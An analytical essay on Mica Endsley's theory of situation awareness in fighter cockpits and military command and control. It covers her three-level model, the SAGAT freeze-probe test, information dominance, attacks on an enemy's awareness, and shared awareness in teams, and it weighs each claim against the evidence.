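# Mica Endsley on situation awareness in military command and control

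## Situation awareness and the design of fighter cockpits

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them, what it means for what they are trying to do, and what is likely to happen next. The term came from military aviators. In the late 1980s Mica Endsley, an American engineer in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, formally defined it, developed a theory of how pilots gain and lose it, and devised a way to test whether a cockpit helps their awareness. She later applied all three to command and control, the people, procedures and systems by which commanders direct forces and learn what those forces are doing.

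Endsley developed these ideas at the aircraft maker Northrop, where she wrote technical reports on pilots' awareness from 1987 onward. She completed a doctorate on the subject at the University of Southern California in 1990 and then worked in industrial engineering at Texas Tech University. She later founded the research firm SA Technologies, whose publication list includes work on infantry platoon leaders, anesthesia, power grids and self-driving cars, as well as her 2012 presidential address to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. She was Chief Scientist of the US Air Force from 2013 to 2015, and her 2015 report "Autonomous Horizons" covers autonomy for that service.

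*Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997) sets out the theory of situation awareness for the Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory, drawing most of its examples from fighter cockpits. Endsley's co-author was William M. Jones, not Debra G. Jones, with whom she wrote the book *Designing for Situation Awareness*.

### The three levels

Endsley published her definition of situation awareness in 1988 and has kept to it. Level 1 is perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space". For a pilot, these are other aircraft, mountains and warning lights, along with their speed, position and other relevant features. Level 2 is comprehending what those elements mean together and in relation to the pilot's goals. Level 3 is projecting "their status in the near future".

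Endsley and Jones follow one encounter through all three levels of situation awareness. A pilot detects several aircraft and recognizes them as enemy fighters approaching in a particular arrangement (level 1). The pilot matches the arrangement to a learned formation and so sees the aircraft as a single group with a probable purpose (level 2). The pilot then works out the likely attacks from knowledge of how that formation attacks and from the position and heading of his or her own aircraft (level 3), and uses a rehearsed tactic to evade. A novice might see the same aircraft just as clearly but get no further than level 1.

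Endsley separates SA from the decisions and actions that follow it, such as a maneuver. She places it in the first two steps of John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), but expects it to determine most of what happens in the other two. Endsley and Jones cite a study by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller of 183 decisions by tactical commanders. In 95% of them, the commanders recognized the type of situation and took the usual action for it, with little or no comparison of options. If commanders and pilots decide this way, a mistake about the situation leads almost directly to a mistaken action.

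Endsley's definition was one of many. *Situation Awareness* (Vidulich, Dominguez and colleagues, 1994), a review for the same laboratory, tabulated fifteen. Several of them treat SA as an ability that a pilot has or lacks. Dominguez argued against that usage because a pilot with the ability can still lose SA on a given flight through fatigue or lack of recent training. Endsley's definition describes a state of knowledge at a particular moment, which suits engineers because a new display can change what a pilot knows, whereas an ability is mostly a matter for selection and training.

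### Attention, memory and experience

People can attend to only a little at a time, so attending more closely to one thing makes them less aware of something else. Endsley reviewed National Transportation Safety Board reports on airliner accidents and attributed 31% of the accidents involving pilot error to poor SA caused by problems of attention in acquiring data. Working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine what they have just perceived, also limits SA. A pilot new to a situation has to use this same store to combine new readings with existing knowledge, think ahead and choose an action.

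Experienced pilots work around these limits with mental models, which are learned understandings of how a system or an opponent works. A pilot uses the model to judge which features to look at, what they mean together and what is likely to happen next. The situation need not match the model exactly, because people are good at finding the nearest known type. Mental models also provide default values, so a pilot who has identified an aircraft can assume its usual performance and behavior without having observed either.

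Endsley and Jones support this with evidence from the air war in Vietnam, where most of the pilots lost went down during their first ten missions. They argue that new aircrew had not yet built the mental models they needed, and that the Air Force created training programs such as Red Flag so that crews could build them without combat losses. The pattern fits the theory but could also have other explanations. New aircrew lacked more than mental models, and those who survived ten missions may have been better pilots from the start.

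Goals also direct attention. A pilot with a clear goal looks for the information that serves it and ignores the rest. This is efficient until something happens that should change the goal, and then striking events in the environment have to redirect the pilot's attention. Endsley and Jones call these two modes goal-driven and data-driven processing, and they hold that a pilot must keep alternating between them. A pilot who only reacts to events becomes overloaded and achieves little, but pursuing only the current goal means missing signs that another has become more urgent.

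Each of these shortcuts can mislead. A pre-mission briefing creates expectations, and pilots process information faster when it matches them and make more errors when it does not. Default values are wrong whenever the opponent does something unusual. Habit is useful for handling stick and rudder, but it makes pilots less responsive to anything new when they judge a situation. Stress makes this worse by narrowing attention to whatever already seems central, and in emergencies the lethal factor is often something else.

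### From a pilot's goals to a display

For Endsley, SA exists only in a person's mind. A sensor captures part of the available information about the world, the display shows part of what the sensor captured, and the pilot takes in part of what the display shows. A cockpit can therefore contain every fact a pilot needs while the pilot has poor SA, and nobody can judge how good a display is by listing what it shows. So her method, SA-oriented design, starts by analyzing the pilot's job and ends by testing the pilot's SA.

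The designer first works out the SA requirements, which are what a person must perceive, understand and project to make the decisions a given job requires. A fighter pilot wants to stay alive, to navigate to some point and to destroy enemies. The analyst breaks each goal into subgoals, identifies the decisions each subgoal involves, and asks what the pilot has to know to make them. Endsley calls this goal-directed task analysis. According to Vidulich and colleagues, she began her 1993 study of air-to-air combat with open interviews of experts. She then watched simulated combat, drew the goals, subgoals and information needs as tree diagrams, and had experts criticize the diagrams. Finally, she sent a questionnaire to a second group of experts, who judged how critical each item was.

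An analysis of this kind often changes what the cockpit should show. Pilots need to know where they are in relation to their base, next fix point or target, and where they are supposed to be, rather than their longitude and latitude as such. A computer can work out this level 2 information and present it directly.

Endsley and Jones give eight guidelines for turning requirements into displays, and they illustrate the first with fuel. When a display shows only raw quantities such as fuel remaining, speed and altitude, the pilot has to calculate how far the aircraft can still go. A better display shows the time and distance left on the fuel, which gives the pilot an understanding or a projection without the need to calculate it in working memory. A related guideline is to help operators directly with projecting future events, which they regard as one of the hardest parts of SA, especially for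 less experienced operators.

Information should also sit together by goal. Cockpit designers can easily end up with one display for each sensor or subsystem, so that a pilot about to fire has to collect the relevant facts from several places. For the goal of using a weapon, Endsley and Jones would put these in one integrated presentation:

- the selected target and the speed at which the range is opening or closing
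- the selected weapon and its firing envelope, meaning the region from which a shot can reach the target
- the probability of a kill
- the time until the pilot can use the weapon

Color and flashing lights draw attention away from the pilot's current task. Under the guidelines, designers should reserve them for cues that call for a change of goal. They should also find out which cues experts use to recognize a familiar type of situation and make those cues stand out. When the pilot already has too much to look at, a synthesized voice or a sound that seems to come from a particular direction can convey some of the information.

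Endsley and Jones warn against going beyond grouping information by goal and having a computer reduce clutter by hiding everything unrelated to the pilot's current goal. They give the example of a pilot who concentrates on evading a missile, neglects the goal of staying clear of the terrain, and flies into the ground. A display filtered by the current goal would have hidden the altitude as irrelevant to evading the missile, though it was the one reading that could have prompted the pilot to change goals.

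Endsley and Jones's remedy is to show detail on the current goal while keeping an overview of all the goals visible at all times. The designer has to provide for the goals the pilot has now, may have later and should be worrying about. They still encourage filtering out information that is irrelevant to all of these goals. Designers need the full list of SA requirements to tell clutter from necessary background, so information that the task analysis misses will also be missing from the cockpit.

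The missile case is a strong argument against one kind of filter, but it does not settle how much an overview should contain or whether a frightened pilot with narrowed attention would look at it. Endsley and Jones word several of the guidelines as hypotheses, and they cite design projects that used the guidelines, not measured gains in awareness. The test at the end of the process therefore has to provide the evidence that a design improves awareness.

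### Testing by freezing the simulation

Endsley's test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. She describes it in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), the proceedings of a conference on the subject. While a pilot flies a simulated mission, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment and blanks the displays. The pilot quickly answers questions about the situation at that moment, and then the mission resumes. The questions come from the SA requirements and cover all three levels. The simulator's computer records the true values at the freeze, and an expert observer with access to all the information judges the answers that a computer cannot check. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance, for instance within 10 miles per hour of the actual groundspeed.

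The alternatives all have defects that the freeze avoids. Pilots who rate their own awareness cannot account for what they unknowingly missed, and a good or bad result influences their ratings. Forgetting and hindsight distort answers given after the mission, while questions asked during the flight interfere with flying. Kills and losses depend on many factors besides awareness.

Much of the procedure is meant to stop pilots from preparing. If freezes always follow certain events, pilots work out the pattern, as Endsley found in earlier trials. If the questions cover only the feature under test, pilots shift their attention to it, and their scores rise while their awareness of other things falls. She therefore recommends freezing the simulation at random times and drawing questions at random from the whole list. She also recommends 30 to 60 samples of each question for each design being compared,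 so SAGAT takes a lot of work in addition to the task analysis it requires.

The main objection to freezing a simulated fight to question pilots is that this changes the fight. Pilots who expect questions might fly differently, and an interruption might break their concentration or give them a rest. To test this objection, Endsley had six former military fighter pilots, with an average of 2,803 flying hours, each fly 15 simulated missions alone against four computer-controlled enemies. In a third of the 90 missions, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In another third, they knew there might be a freeze, but none occurred. In the remaining third, they had the same warning and the simulation stopped once for two minutes.

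The number of kills was almost identical in the three conditions (p = 0.861, where a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant). Pilots died slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.223). They also told her the warning made no difference to them. Endsley concluded that the method does not intrude on performance.

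The experiment answers the crude form of the objection by showing that a freeze does not wreck a simulated mission. It is weaker evidence that freezes have no effect at all. Thirty missions per condition could easily be too few to detect a small difference, and the statistical analysis treats the 90 missions as independent although they came from only six people. Kills and losses are also coarse measures, since a pilot could shift attention toward likely questions without being shot down more often. Endsley suggested that cautious experimenters run half their trials without freezes as a check.

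Other critics doubted what the answers measure. Charles Billings, in the opening commentary of Garland and Endsley's volume, objected that "you cannot measure or quantify an abstraction", and he warned that explaining errors by a loss of SA is circular. His first objection does little to undermine SAGAT, because he accepted that researchers can evaluate what a person knows about the relevant features of a situation, and a SAGAT score is meant to measure only that. The charge of circularity does apply to accident reviews such as the one behind the 31% figure, where the analyst works back from a crash to a lapse of awareness, whereas a SAGAT score is recorded before anyone knows how the mission ended.

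Martin Fracker, an Air Force researcher whose papers Vidulich and colleagues also summarize, raised a harder problem. SA mixes what people have just perceived with what they already knew, and a test that relies on memory cannot easily separate the two. SAGAT does not separate them, and Endsley tells pilots to guess when they are unsure, reasoning that experienced people also use default values in real decisions. That is consistent with her theory, but it means that a pilot can score well with a bad display if the pilot's expectations are correct. A scenario in which the enemy behaves unusually would show whether the pilot's answers came from the display or from expectations.

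Early evidence on reliability was limited and mixed. Endsley and Cheryl Bolstad found that four people got consistent SAGAT scores across two sets of trials. Fracker used a simpler task of his own, also freezing a simulation to ask about the identity and location of objects, but none of his measures was highly reliable from one session to the next. The question was still open in military testing three decades later. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) adopts Endsley's three-level model as a common definition for testers and calls for measurement standards.

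### Whether awareness wins fights

Endsley's 1990 study tested the link between awareness and success in simulated air combat between two teams of pilots with different goals and rules of engagement. She measured their awareness with SAGAT and their performance by kills and losses. On one team, a pilot who had SA of a particular enemy aircraft was significantly more likely to kill that aircraft later. The other team gained less from its awareness because its equipment and rules of engagement limited how it could act. According to Endsley and Jones, SA was related to performance only for pilots with the technical and operational capability to use it.

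That reading is sensible, and it usefully corrects the idea that better knowledge always leads to more wins. But the teams differed in equipment, rules and goals at the same time, so the study cannot show which of these prevented the benefit.

Poor awareness did not always lead to poor results either. Endsley and Jones report, as a finding of the same study, that pilots who realized their SA was poor could change their behavior and reduce the danger. Vidulich and colleagues, summarizing the original paper, describe this only as a possibility, so it is best treated as a plausible explanation. It fits a distinction that matters to Endsley and Jones, between how good a person's picture is and how far the person trusts it. Someone who has a poor picture and doubts it will hold back or look for more information, while someone who trusts it will act boldly and may draw others in. Endsley and Jones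 consider this combination of a poor picture and high confidence the most dangerous.

Later research in many fields supports a limited connection between SA and task performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, found a moderate positive association. A better cockpit display may well raise SAGAT scores without improving the kill ratio if the pilot is limited by the missiles or the rules of engagement.

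## Information dominance and attacks on an opponent's awareness

After the 1991 Gulf War, American military planners began to treat information as something to fight over, like land or airspace. The coalition against Iraq had issued a new air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions, every 72 hours, while such cycles typically took weeks. It had also attacked Iraq's command systems, power grids and telecommunications centers, which left Iraqi commanders struggling to direct their forces or detect what the coalition was doing. By 1995 the US Air Force had adopted the goal of information dominance, which means being able to gather, manage, use and protect information while preventing an enemy from doing so.

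The Air Force and the other services expected future forces to consist of small, scattered units linked to a network of sensors, with lower ranks making more of the decisions. It was unclear how people would cope with the data. The Gulf War command center could already handle more than 700,000 telephone calls and 152,000 messages a day, and the planned networks would carry far more. The Armstrong Laboratory therefore commissioned Endsley and Jones to apply the theory of SA to this problem. Gilbert Kuperman, who guided their work at the laboratory, also initiated a companion report by Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure. In *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, Klein (1997) shares much of Endsley's view of decisions but is far more worried about how the new technology would affect them.

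The analyst Martin Libicki had divided information warfare into seven types: command-and-control, intelligence-based, electronic, psychological, hacker, economic and cyber warfare. Endsley and Jones confine themselves to intelligence-based warfare, in which each side uses sensors, smart weapons and current battle information to make decisions in real time and tries to stop the other from doing so. Their argument has four steps:

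1. The side that completes its OODA loop faster gains control of the battle.
2. Forming SA is the slowest and most critical part of the loop.
3. SA depends on information that fits each person's goals, and a greater volume of data does not provide it.
4. Information dominance therefore means building SA on one's own side and denying it to the enemy.

### Whether the faster side wins

In the OODA loop described by Air Force colonel John Boyd, sensors and people first observe. Commanders then orient by interpreting the observations through their experience and culture, which also influence what they look for next. They decide, field units act, and the results give everyone something new to observe. A side that completes this cycle quickly can act again before its enemy has dealt with the previous action. Endsley and Jones apply the loop to individual crews, local headquarters and national staffs,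 and want to shorten it at every level.

Their main evidence, the Gulf War, is weak. They acknowledge that many factors contributed to the coalition's victory, and that the coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles despite its information advantage.

Air Force trials later in the 1990s provide better evidence, at least for fighter combat. Alberts, Garstka and colleagues (2001), in *Understanding Information Age Warfare*, describe a comparison between F-15 pilots who had only voice radio and pilots who also had Link-16, a data link that shows each pilot what the others' sensors have found. Over more than 12,000 sorties, the data link raised the average kill ratio from 3.10:1 to 8.11:1 by day and from 3.62:1 to 9.40:1 at night. Nobody measured the pilots' awareness, and the pilots also developed new tactics to exploit the link, so the trials don't show how much of the improvement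 came from faster or better SA.

Alberts and colleagues are leading advocates of network-centric warfare, the idea that linking sensors, commanders and weapons makes a force more effective. Yet they call the OODA loop outdated and consider it an error to extend it from pilots to whole organizations. A pilot is one person making one decision at a time, while a military organization has several levels of command. The senior levels make fewer decisions and have to look further ahead, and their guidance can be out of date by the time it reaches the units. Besides choosing between options, a headquarters has to set objectives, responsibilities and limits for many subordinates.

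Endsley and Jones partly anticipate this by describing loops at several levels, but they do not explain what happens when the loops run at different speeds. Klein gives an example from the process they admire. In the exercises he and his colleagues observed, the 72-hour air tasking cycle ran like a production line, and the commander's only visible contribution was to set the percentage of sorties for each kind of mission. The reasons for choosing a target sometimes failed to reach the people who planned the strike, and aircraft then attacked with the wrong munitions. A faster cycle could simply produce more of these strikes. Speed is clearly valuable in a duel between pilots, but in a large organization its value depends on whether the people who carry out a decision also learn the reasons for it.

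### Whether awareness is the slow part

Endsley and Jones give no timings to support their claim that achieving situation awareness (SA) takes longer than the rest of the loop. They infer the importance of SA from research on how experienced people make decisions. If a commander who recognizes a situation immediately knows what to do, most of the work must be in recognizing it.

The study of 183 command decisions that Endsley and Jones cite supports this reasoning, though they misstate its result. For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced personnel from Navy air-defense cruisers and reconstructed 14 real incidents. Of the 183 decisions, 103 were judgments about what the situation was. Endsley and Jones apply a figure of 95% to all 183, but it covers only the options for action, which the officers nearly always generated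 by recognition. To judge the situation, officers either matched its features to a known type or built a story that explained them. Klein, drawing on a later publication from the same research, reports that they matched features in 87% of these cases and built stories in 12%. In one such story, an unidentified aircraft was flying erratically because it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier.

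The correct figures fit Endsley's theory quite well, since more than half of the decisions concerned the situation itself. But the officers recalled their reasoning in interviews, and the study did not time the stages of a decision or test whether better awareness led to better results. It also concerns experienced people under time pressure. Klein expects people to compare options more formally when they are novices, have plenty of time, or must justify a choice to others. Endsley and Jones make a similar exception for long-range planning.

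The claim that SA is critical has better support than the claim that it is slow. Alberts and colleagues report that, across hundreds of decision cycles in real operations and exercises, the quality of understanding was the best single predictor of good decisions and mission success. The slowest part of the decision cycle probably varies with the level of command. Endsley and Jones themselves explain that an air tasking order takes a long time because staff must write a plan for many teams and brief them all on it, and the intelligence is old by the time they finish. Much of that delay comes after the situation has been assessed.

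More recently, the Mitchell Institute's *Order In Chaos* says US forces can master observation and orientation across the spectrum of conflict, but warns that centralized decision-makers could become saturated with information. Endsley would not count this as mastery, because saturated commanders lack SA however good their sensors are. The warning does suggest that faster collection has moved the bottleneck to headquarters.

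Klein doubts that quicker awareness would make commanders better informed when they act. He compares it to radar on ships. Captains used it to sail faster, so accidents stayed at the same level. A commander who once needed an hour to become 70% confident, and now needs half an hour, will probably decide after half an hour. On this view, new technology shortens the loop, as Endsley and Jones hope, but leaves decisions just as uncertain.

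### More data and better data

Endsley and Jones hold that the same message can be essential to one person and noise to another. They propose sending each person the information his or her SA requirements call for, in a form that is quick to use.

Later experiments support their doubts about the volume of information. Marusich and colleagues (2016), one of them from Endsley's firm SA Technologies, had 24 civilian employees of an Army laboratory direct four units on a map to capture targets. Each participant received one, five or nine intelligence reports per target. Half of the reports were correct and the others were off by one square, so a participant could sometimes pinpoint a target by combining them. For example, sightings at C7 and C9 meant that the target was at C8. The extra reports did not improve performance. In a second experiment with pairs of players, more information again did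 not help, and it lowered the players' trust and their ratings of their own SA.

All the information in these experiments was relevant to the task, so the result is a problem for any plan that relies only on sending people relevant data. The participants still had to combine the reports themselves while new targets kept appearing. This fits Endsley's advice to have the system integrate information before displaying it, although the experiments did not test such a display.

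Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, studied 29 top Israeli Air Force commanders in 74 simulated air-defense sessions. Complete information usually improved their performance, but it did not help field commanders under time pressure. The benefit seems to depend on whether people have time to use the information.

Klein agrees that too much data harms decisions. He cites research in which weather forecasters agreed less with one another as they got more and better information. But he disagrees that the remedy is to process the data first. He flatly rejects the common belief that people build SA by turning data into information, then knowledge, then understanding, and he cites a 1996 paper by Endsley and Michelle Robertson as an example of it. Endsley and Jones use the same sequence in their report and place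 SA in its last two stages.

In Klein's view, experts often work in the other direction. They form an idea of what is happening, and the idea tells them which data to look for. Highly skilled forecasters sometimes plotted weather data by hand because the computer's plots were too coarse to show subtle local features. Veteran controllers of air battles told his colleagues that they had understood the situation better when they marked radar targets with grease pencils than when computers tagged the aircraft for them. He lists six ways in which information technology can obstruct expertise:

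- too much data
- data that someone or something else has already processed
- too many fixed procedures
- compulsory formal analysis
- passive users who receive information instead of seeking it
- displays that hide the overall picture

The two positions are closer than Klein makes them sound. Endsley's theory includes goal-driven search, and she and Jones warn that people may need low-level details to recognize a pattern. But the two still conflict over design. Endsley recommends displays that present the finished meaning of the data. Such a display saves a pilot from doing arithmetic in a fight, but it may also hide the detail that would have shown an expert that the computer was wrong. Klein would let experts reach the raw data when they need it. Most of his evidence comes from forecasters and observed exercises, and he presents the danger to military staffs as a set of hypotheses. Both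 kinds of display could give people less data at first and more on request.

Klein also proposes treating information dominance as a struggle over SA, and so accepts much of Endsley and Jones's conclusion. But the definition he adopts from Kuperman and Randall Whitaker counts an advantage in information as dominance only if it leads to more effective action. This is a useful correction, since Endsley's own air-combat study had found that awareness helped only pilots who could act on it. This effect is also hard to measure. In *Exploring Information Superiority*, Perry, Signori and Boon (2004) developed mathematical measures of information quality and shared awareness for the Pentagon, but called a quantifiable link between better information systems and combat outcomes "extremely elusive".

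### Turning the design guidelines against an enemy

If good design helps people gain SA, Endsley and Jones reason, then doing the opposite to the enemy should take it away. They invert what they recommend for friendly forces:

| For one's own side | Against the enemy |
|---|---|
| Deliver the information each person needs on time | Withhold, delay or falsify information, or bury it under a mass of other messages |
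| Integrate information and organize it by goal | Disorganize it and change the order in which it arrives |
| Help people recognize the type of situation | Supply cues that fit a false picture |
| Help people project what will happen next | Use feints and behave unpredictably |

Endsley and Jones's main example is the Allied deception before the D-Day landings of 1944. German commanders had information pointing to Normandy, but they expected the invasion at Calais and positioned their forces accordingly. They were convinced that General George Patton would lead it, and the Allies encouraged this belief by inventing a force with radio traffic, combat units and support organizations. Endsley and Jones argue that once a picture of the situation seems to make sense, it is very hard to dislodge, even with conflicting information.

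The example doesn't fit well with their aim of lengthening the enemy's OODA loop, because a deceived commander may go through the loop quickly and decide to act in the wrong place. Delaying messages slows an enemy, whereas a successful deception leads him to use his time and effort in ways that hurt him.

Changing the order of information is a subtler method, because every item can be true. Endsley and Jones cite research by Leonard Adelman and colleagues on officers who operated Patriot air-defense missiles. Presenting the same information in a different order made as much as a fivefold difference to whether the officers decided to engage an aircraft. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) likewise reports that Patriot officers in simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, made different identifications and took different actions depending on the sequence, but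 only "under certain conditions".

Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, found that officers' earlier impression prevailed if they could explain away the latest information; otherwise, the latest information had more influence. The effect appeared in both individuals and two-person teams.

This is good evidence that training does not stop the order of events from influencing people's judgment, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could use the effect as a weapon. The experimenters controlled everything the officers saw, whereas an attacker would have to control the timing of messages inside an enemy's system and predict which ones the enemy could explain away. Otherwise, the manipulation might push the enemy's decision away from what the attacker wanted.

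Any attempt to turn Endsley's approach against an opponent faces a similar difficulty. Her task analysis depends on interviews with experts, but an attacker can seldom interview enemy commanders and has to guess at their goals and mental models from intelligence. The Allies could exploit the German belief about Patton only because they knew or correctly guessed that the Germans held it.

### Confidence in a wrong picture

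People's confidence in their picture of a situation depends on how far they trust the sensors, colleagues or organizations that supplied the information, and on how far they trust themselves to interpret it. Endsley and Jones, drawing on work by Christ, McKeever and Huff, combine good or poor SA with high or low confidence:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good SA | Acts on a sound picture, probably with a good outcome | Hesitates or gathers more information, and wastes the advantage |
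| Poor SA | Acts boldly on a false picture and may draw others in | Holds back or gathers more information, and may avoid disaster |

Being confident but wrong is the worst of these because people who are sure they understand the situation stop looking for information that could correct them. They can also spread the error to teammates who might otherwise have caught it.

The four combinations show that attacks on awareness can have opposite aims. Flooding an enemy with contradictory reports makes him hesitate because he doubts even the true ones, whereas the D-Day deception was meant to make the Germans certain of a false story. Using both at once could be self-defeating, since an enemy who notices one false report may start to question the story too.

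A force can also become confidently wrong without any enemy action. Klein describes an exercise in which a large command-post screen showed day-old sightings of enemy tanks. Other areas looked clear and therefore safe for landing troops, but some looked clear only because they had no sensors. The display sometimes led the officers in charge to misread the situation.

In their second experiment, Marusich and colleagues tested the effect of misplaced trust more directly by giving some pairs of players false reliability labels for intelligence sources. A source that was 90% accurate, for example, might be labeled 10% accurate. Pairs given false labels performed worse and had poorer SA.

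The matrix is a simplification, and Endsley and Jones give no data on how often each combination leads to the outcome they expect. It also makes caution look safer than it often is in combat. A pilot who correctly doubts his picture of the situation may still die if he delays, and Endsley and Jones note that waiting can do more harm than acting on partial information. How much doubt a person should accept depends on the time available and the consequences of being wrong.

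### Attacks that look like ordinary faults

In *Disruptions, Interruptions and Information Attack* (2001), Endsley and Debra G. Jones ask how an attack on an information system appears to the person who has to notice it. That person already deals with software glitches, crashes, maintenance and forgotten passwords, and has to decide whether a new problem is normal, whether it is connected to other problems, and how it will affect the mission. Endsley and Debra Jones identify four points at which a disruption can interfere, whether or not it was deliberate.

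**Pre-processing.** Information may arrive too fast, too late or disorganized, or sources may contradict each other. People then miss important items, or spend so long sorting that they have little time left to decide.

An interruption draws people's attention to a new task, and they may lose track of their other goals. Air traffic control calls and cockpit alarms constantly interrupt pilots, and investigators have traced many accidents to these interruptions.

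An attacker can make people lose confidence in true information by corrupting a little of the data or merely making a source look unreliable. People then hesitate and spend time checking the information. Endsley and Debra Jones consider this kind of attack particularly hard to detect.

An attacker can make an operator misinterpret an attack as a harmless event by imitating the signs of routine maintenance or a forgotten password, or by suppressing the signs that would reveal something unusual.

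Attacks on interpretation exploit the same skill that makes experts fast. An operator compares what is happening with familiar types of situation, nearly all of which are innocent. If a server fails during scheduled maintenance, the maintenance is the obvious explanation and usually the right one, so the operator may never consider an attack. That explanation also affects how the operator interprets later evidence, so a second failure looks like another effect of the maintenance. Adelman's Patriot research gives this account some independent support, since officers there also kept an early impression when they could explain away later evidence.

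The questions that Endsley and Debra Jones list suggest helping operators see whether several apparently minor problems are connected. Endsley and Jones were using the model to develop decision aids of this kind for the Air Force. Telling operators to be more suspicious would not solve the problem, because attacks do not cause most faults, and a staff that treated each fault as an attack would get little else done.

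They based it on earlier theory and on observations at sites that watch for attacks, and said it was preliminary and needed further observation and testing in aviation. The experiments by Marusich and colleagues are relevant to two parts of it, since extra information and false reliability labels both lowered SA, but their players were capturing targets and did not have to detect an attack. Sarjakivi, Ihanus and Moilanen observed the cyber-defense exercise Locked Shields and, in *Using Wargaming to Model Cyber Defense Decision-Making*, still considered decision-making models under-researched in that field. The critical test would give operators a mixture of real faults and disguised attacks and measure how often they could tell them apart.

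## Shared awareness in networked command and control

Soldiers and aircrew nearly always work in teams, and in the 1990s military planners wanted to connect teams that had previously dealt with each other through a headquarters. In their 1997 report, Endsley and Jones therefore extended the theory of SA from one person to the members of a team, and then to several teams working on one mission.

### Two people in one aircraft

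Team SA is the degree to which every team member has the SA their responsibilities require. Shared SA is the degree to which team members have the same SA on the requirements they have in common. If a copilot knows something that the captain needs to know but doesn't, team SA is poor.

Endsley and Jones illustrate this with the F-15E, a fighter-bomber with a pilot and a weapons systems officer. The two have separate duties, and most of what one knows would only distract the other. But both need to know where the target is and whether the weapons have been released. If they disagree about the target's position, the officer may release the bombs at the wrong time. If the officer releases them without the pilot knowing, the pilot may not turn away in time to escape the explosions.

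For any item that both of them need, such as the target's position, there are four possibilities:

- Both are right.
- One is right and the other is wrong.
- Both are wrong, in different ways.
- Both are wrong in the same way.

They cannot both be right and still disagree, because the comparison covers only items both need, and Endsley and Jones assume each item has one correct answer.

Endsley and Jones consider the last state the most dangerous. Two people who disagree discover the conflict as soon as they talk and can look for more information, but talking only confirms a mistake they share. They may not recognize the mistake until something outside the crew contradicts it, such as an alarm warning of a mountain that should not be on their route.

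Agreement is usually a good sign when people reach it independently, but much less so when they have all read the same faulty display or deferred to the same person. Endsley and Jones cite Torrance's 1953 study of bomber crews, in which crews gave the pilot's opinion more weight than the others' even when it was wrong, and tended to neglect the gunner's and navigator's opinions even when they were right. A network that gives every headquarters the same picture could also let errors go unnoticed, because it removes the separate pictures that might have exposed them.

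Teams can also reach the same understanding without much talk if their members have similar mental models. Endsley and Jones cite a finding by Mosier and Chidester that better aircrews communicated less often than poorer ones, and they suggest shared mental models as the reason. But people who interpret everything alike also tend to make the same mistakes, and Duffy asked why a team whose members think so similarly needs more than one person. Endsley and Jones reply that the models need to overlap only enough for each person to understand and predict actions that affect their own work.

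### From a central plan to direct sharing

In the Gulf War, the air tasking order set out each team's tasks and their timing. Bomber, fighter and surveillance crews shared little detail with each other, and the command center handled changes. If one team ran late or met an unexpected enemy, someone had to work out which other teams this affected and tell them. Endsley and Jones consider the 72-hour planning cycle a major feat but too slow for a battle that departs from the plan.

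The services planned to let units exchange information directly and adjust to each other during the mission. Commanders would still direct the whole force, but information would no longer have to pass through them. Endsley and Jones expected this to shorten the OODA loop. It would also shift much of the work of coordination from the headquarters to the units, which would have to understand how their changes affected everyone else. Units could disagree about whose goal should come first, so they would also need a way to settle disputes quickly.

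Endsley and Jones do not compare the two arrangements in a trial. In the F-15 trials later in the decade, a data link more than doubled the kill ratio, which shows that direct sharing can work very well. But those pilots flew the same kind of aircraft and had similar training. Sharing is harder among an infantry unit, a ship and a bomber crew.

Dispersed teams also lose information that people in one place get without trying. Endsley and Jones compare a passenger in a car with someone talking to the driver from elsewhere. The passenger sees the traffic and the driver's tense face and stops talking, while the caller carries on and wonders why the driver doesn't answer. Pilots in separate aircraft partly make up for this by judging from each other's voices how stressed and how competent a colleague is. A data link that replaced the radio would carry the target's position more precisely but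 lose the tone of voice.

Navy and Air Force units can also read the same message and expect different actions, because "engage" means different things to the two services. Endsley and Michelle Robertson found a similar problem among aircraft maintenance teams, who interpreted the same information quite differently. The teams also passed on decisions without explaining them, and those who had started an action often did not hear how it turned out. They therefore had little chance to learn how the other teams worked.

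### Bandwidth and rehearsal

In 1993 work that Endsley and Jones summarize, Wellens found that a richer connection between separated teams improved neither their SA nor their performance. A fire-rescue team and a police-tow team had to respond to a simulated emergency. Some teams had an audio intercom and two-way television, while others had only computer messages or no link at all.

People mostly talked within their own team. When they contacted the other team, they asked for help or reported progress, but rarely discussed strategy. Under time pressure, they concentrated on their own displays and neglected information from the other team, which was associated with lower SA and poorer performance. Wellens concluded that the kind of information mattered far more than the capacity of the channel.

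This is good evidence against assuming that bandwidth produces awareness. But if teams with no link did as well as teams with television, the emergency may not have required much cooperation. A mission in which one team cannot act until another reports would be a stricter test.

Wellens got a different result when each team combined a person with an automated component. More bandwidth then led to more communication between teams, and the remote team became more aware of patterns developing in the emergency, but the team that originally had the information became less aware of them. Endsley and Jones attribute this loss to automation, which had reduced people's higher-level SA in other studies.

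An exercise by Taylor, Endsley and Henderson (1996) tested preparation instead of equipment. Each team had to locate several objects, complete a mock bombing run and reach the rescue point before a deadline. A team that missed the rescue failed the whole mission. The researchers gave each member slightly different instructions, so the members had to pool what they knew. They also built in traps where events departed from the instructions. Near the end, they offered extra points for three goals that the team could reach in five minutes only by splitting up and rejoining.

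Some teams watched a video previewing the mission, and others received extra planning time. The extra time made little difference, because every team held a planning session anyway. The video helped a great deal while events matched it, but teams that had seen it were far more likely to fall into the traps. It had, in effect, given all the members of a team the same false expectation. They had trusted the preview and had not developed the habits they needed when it turned out to be wrong.

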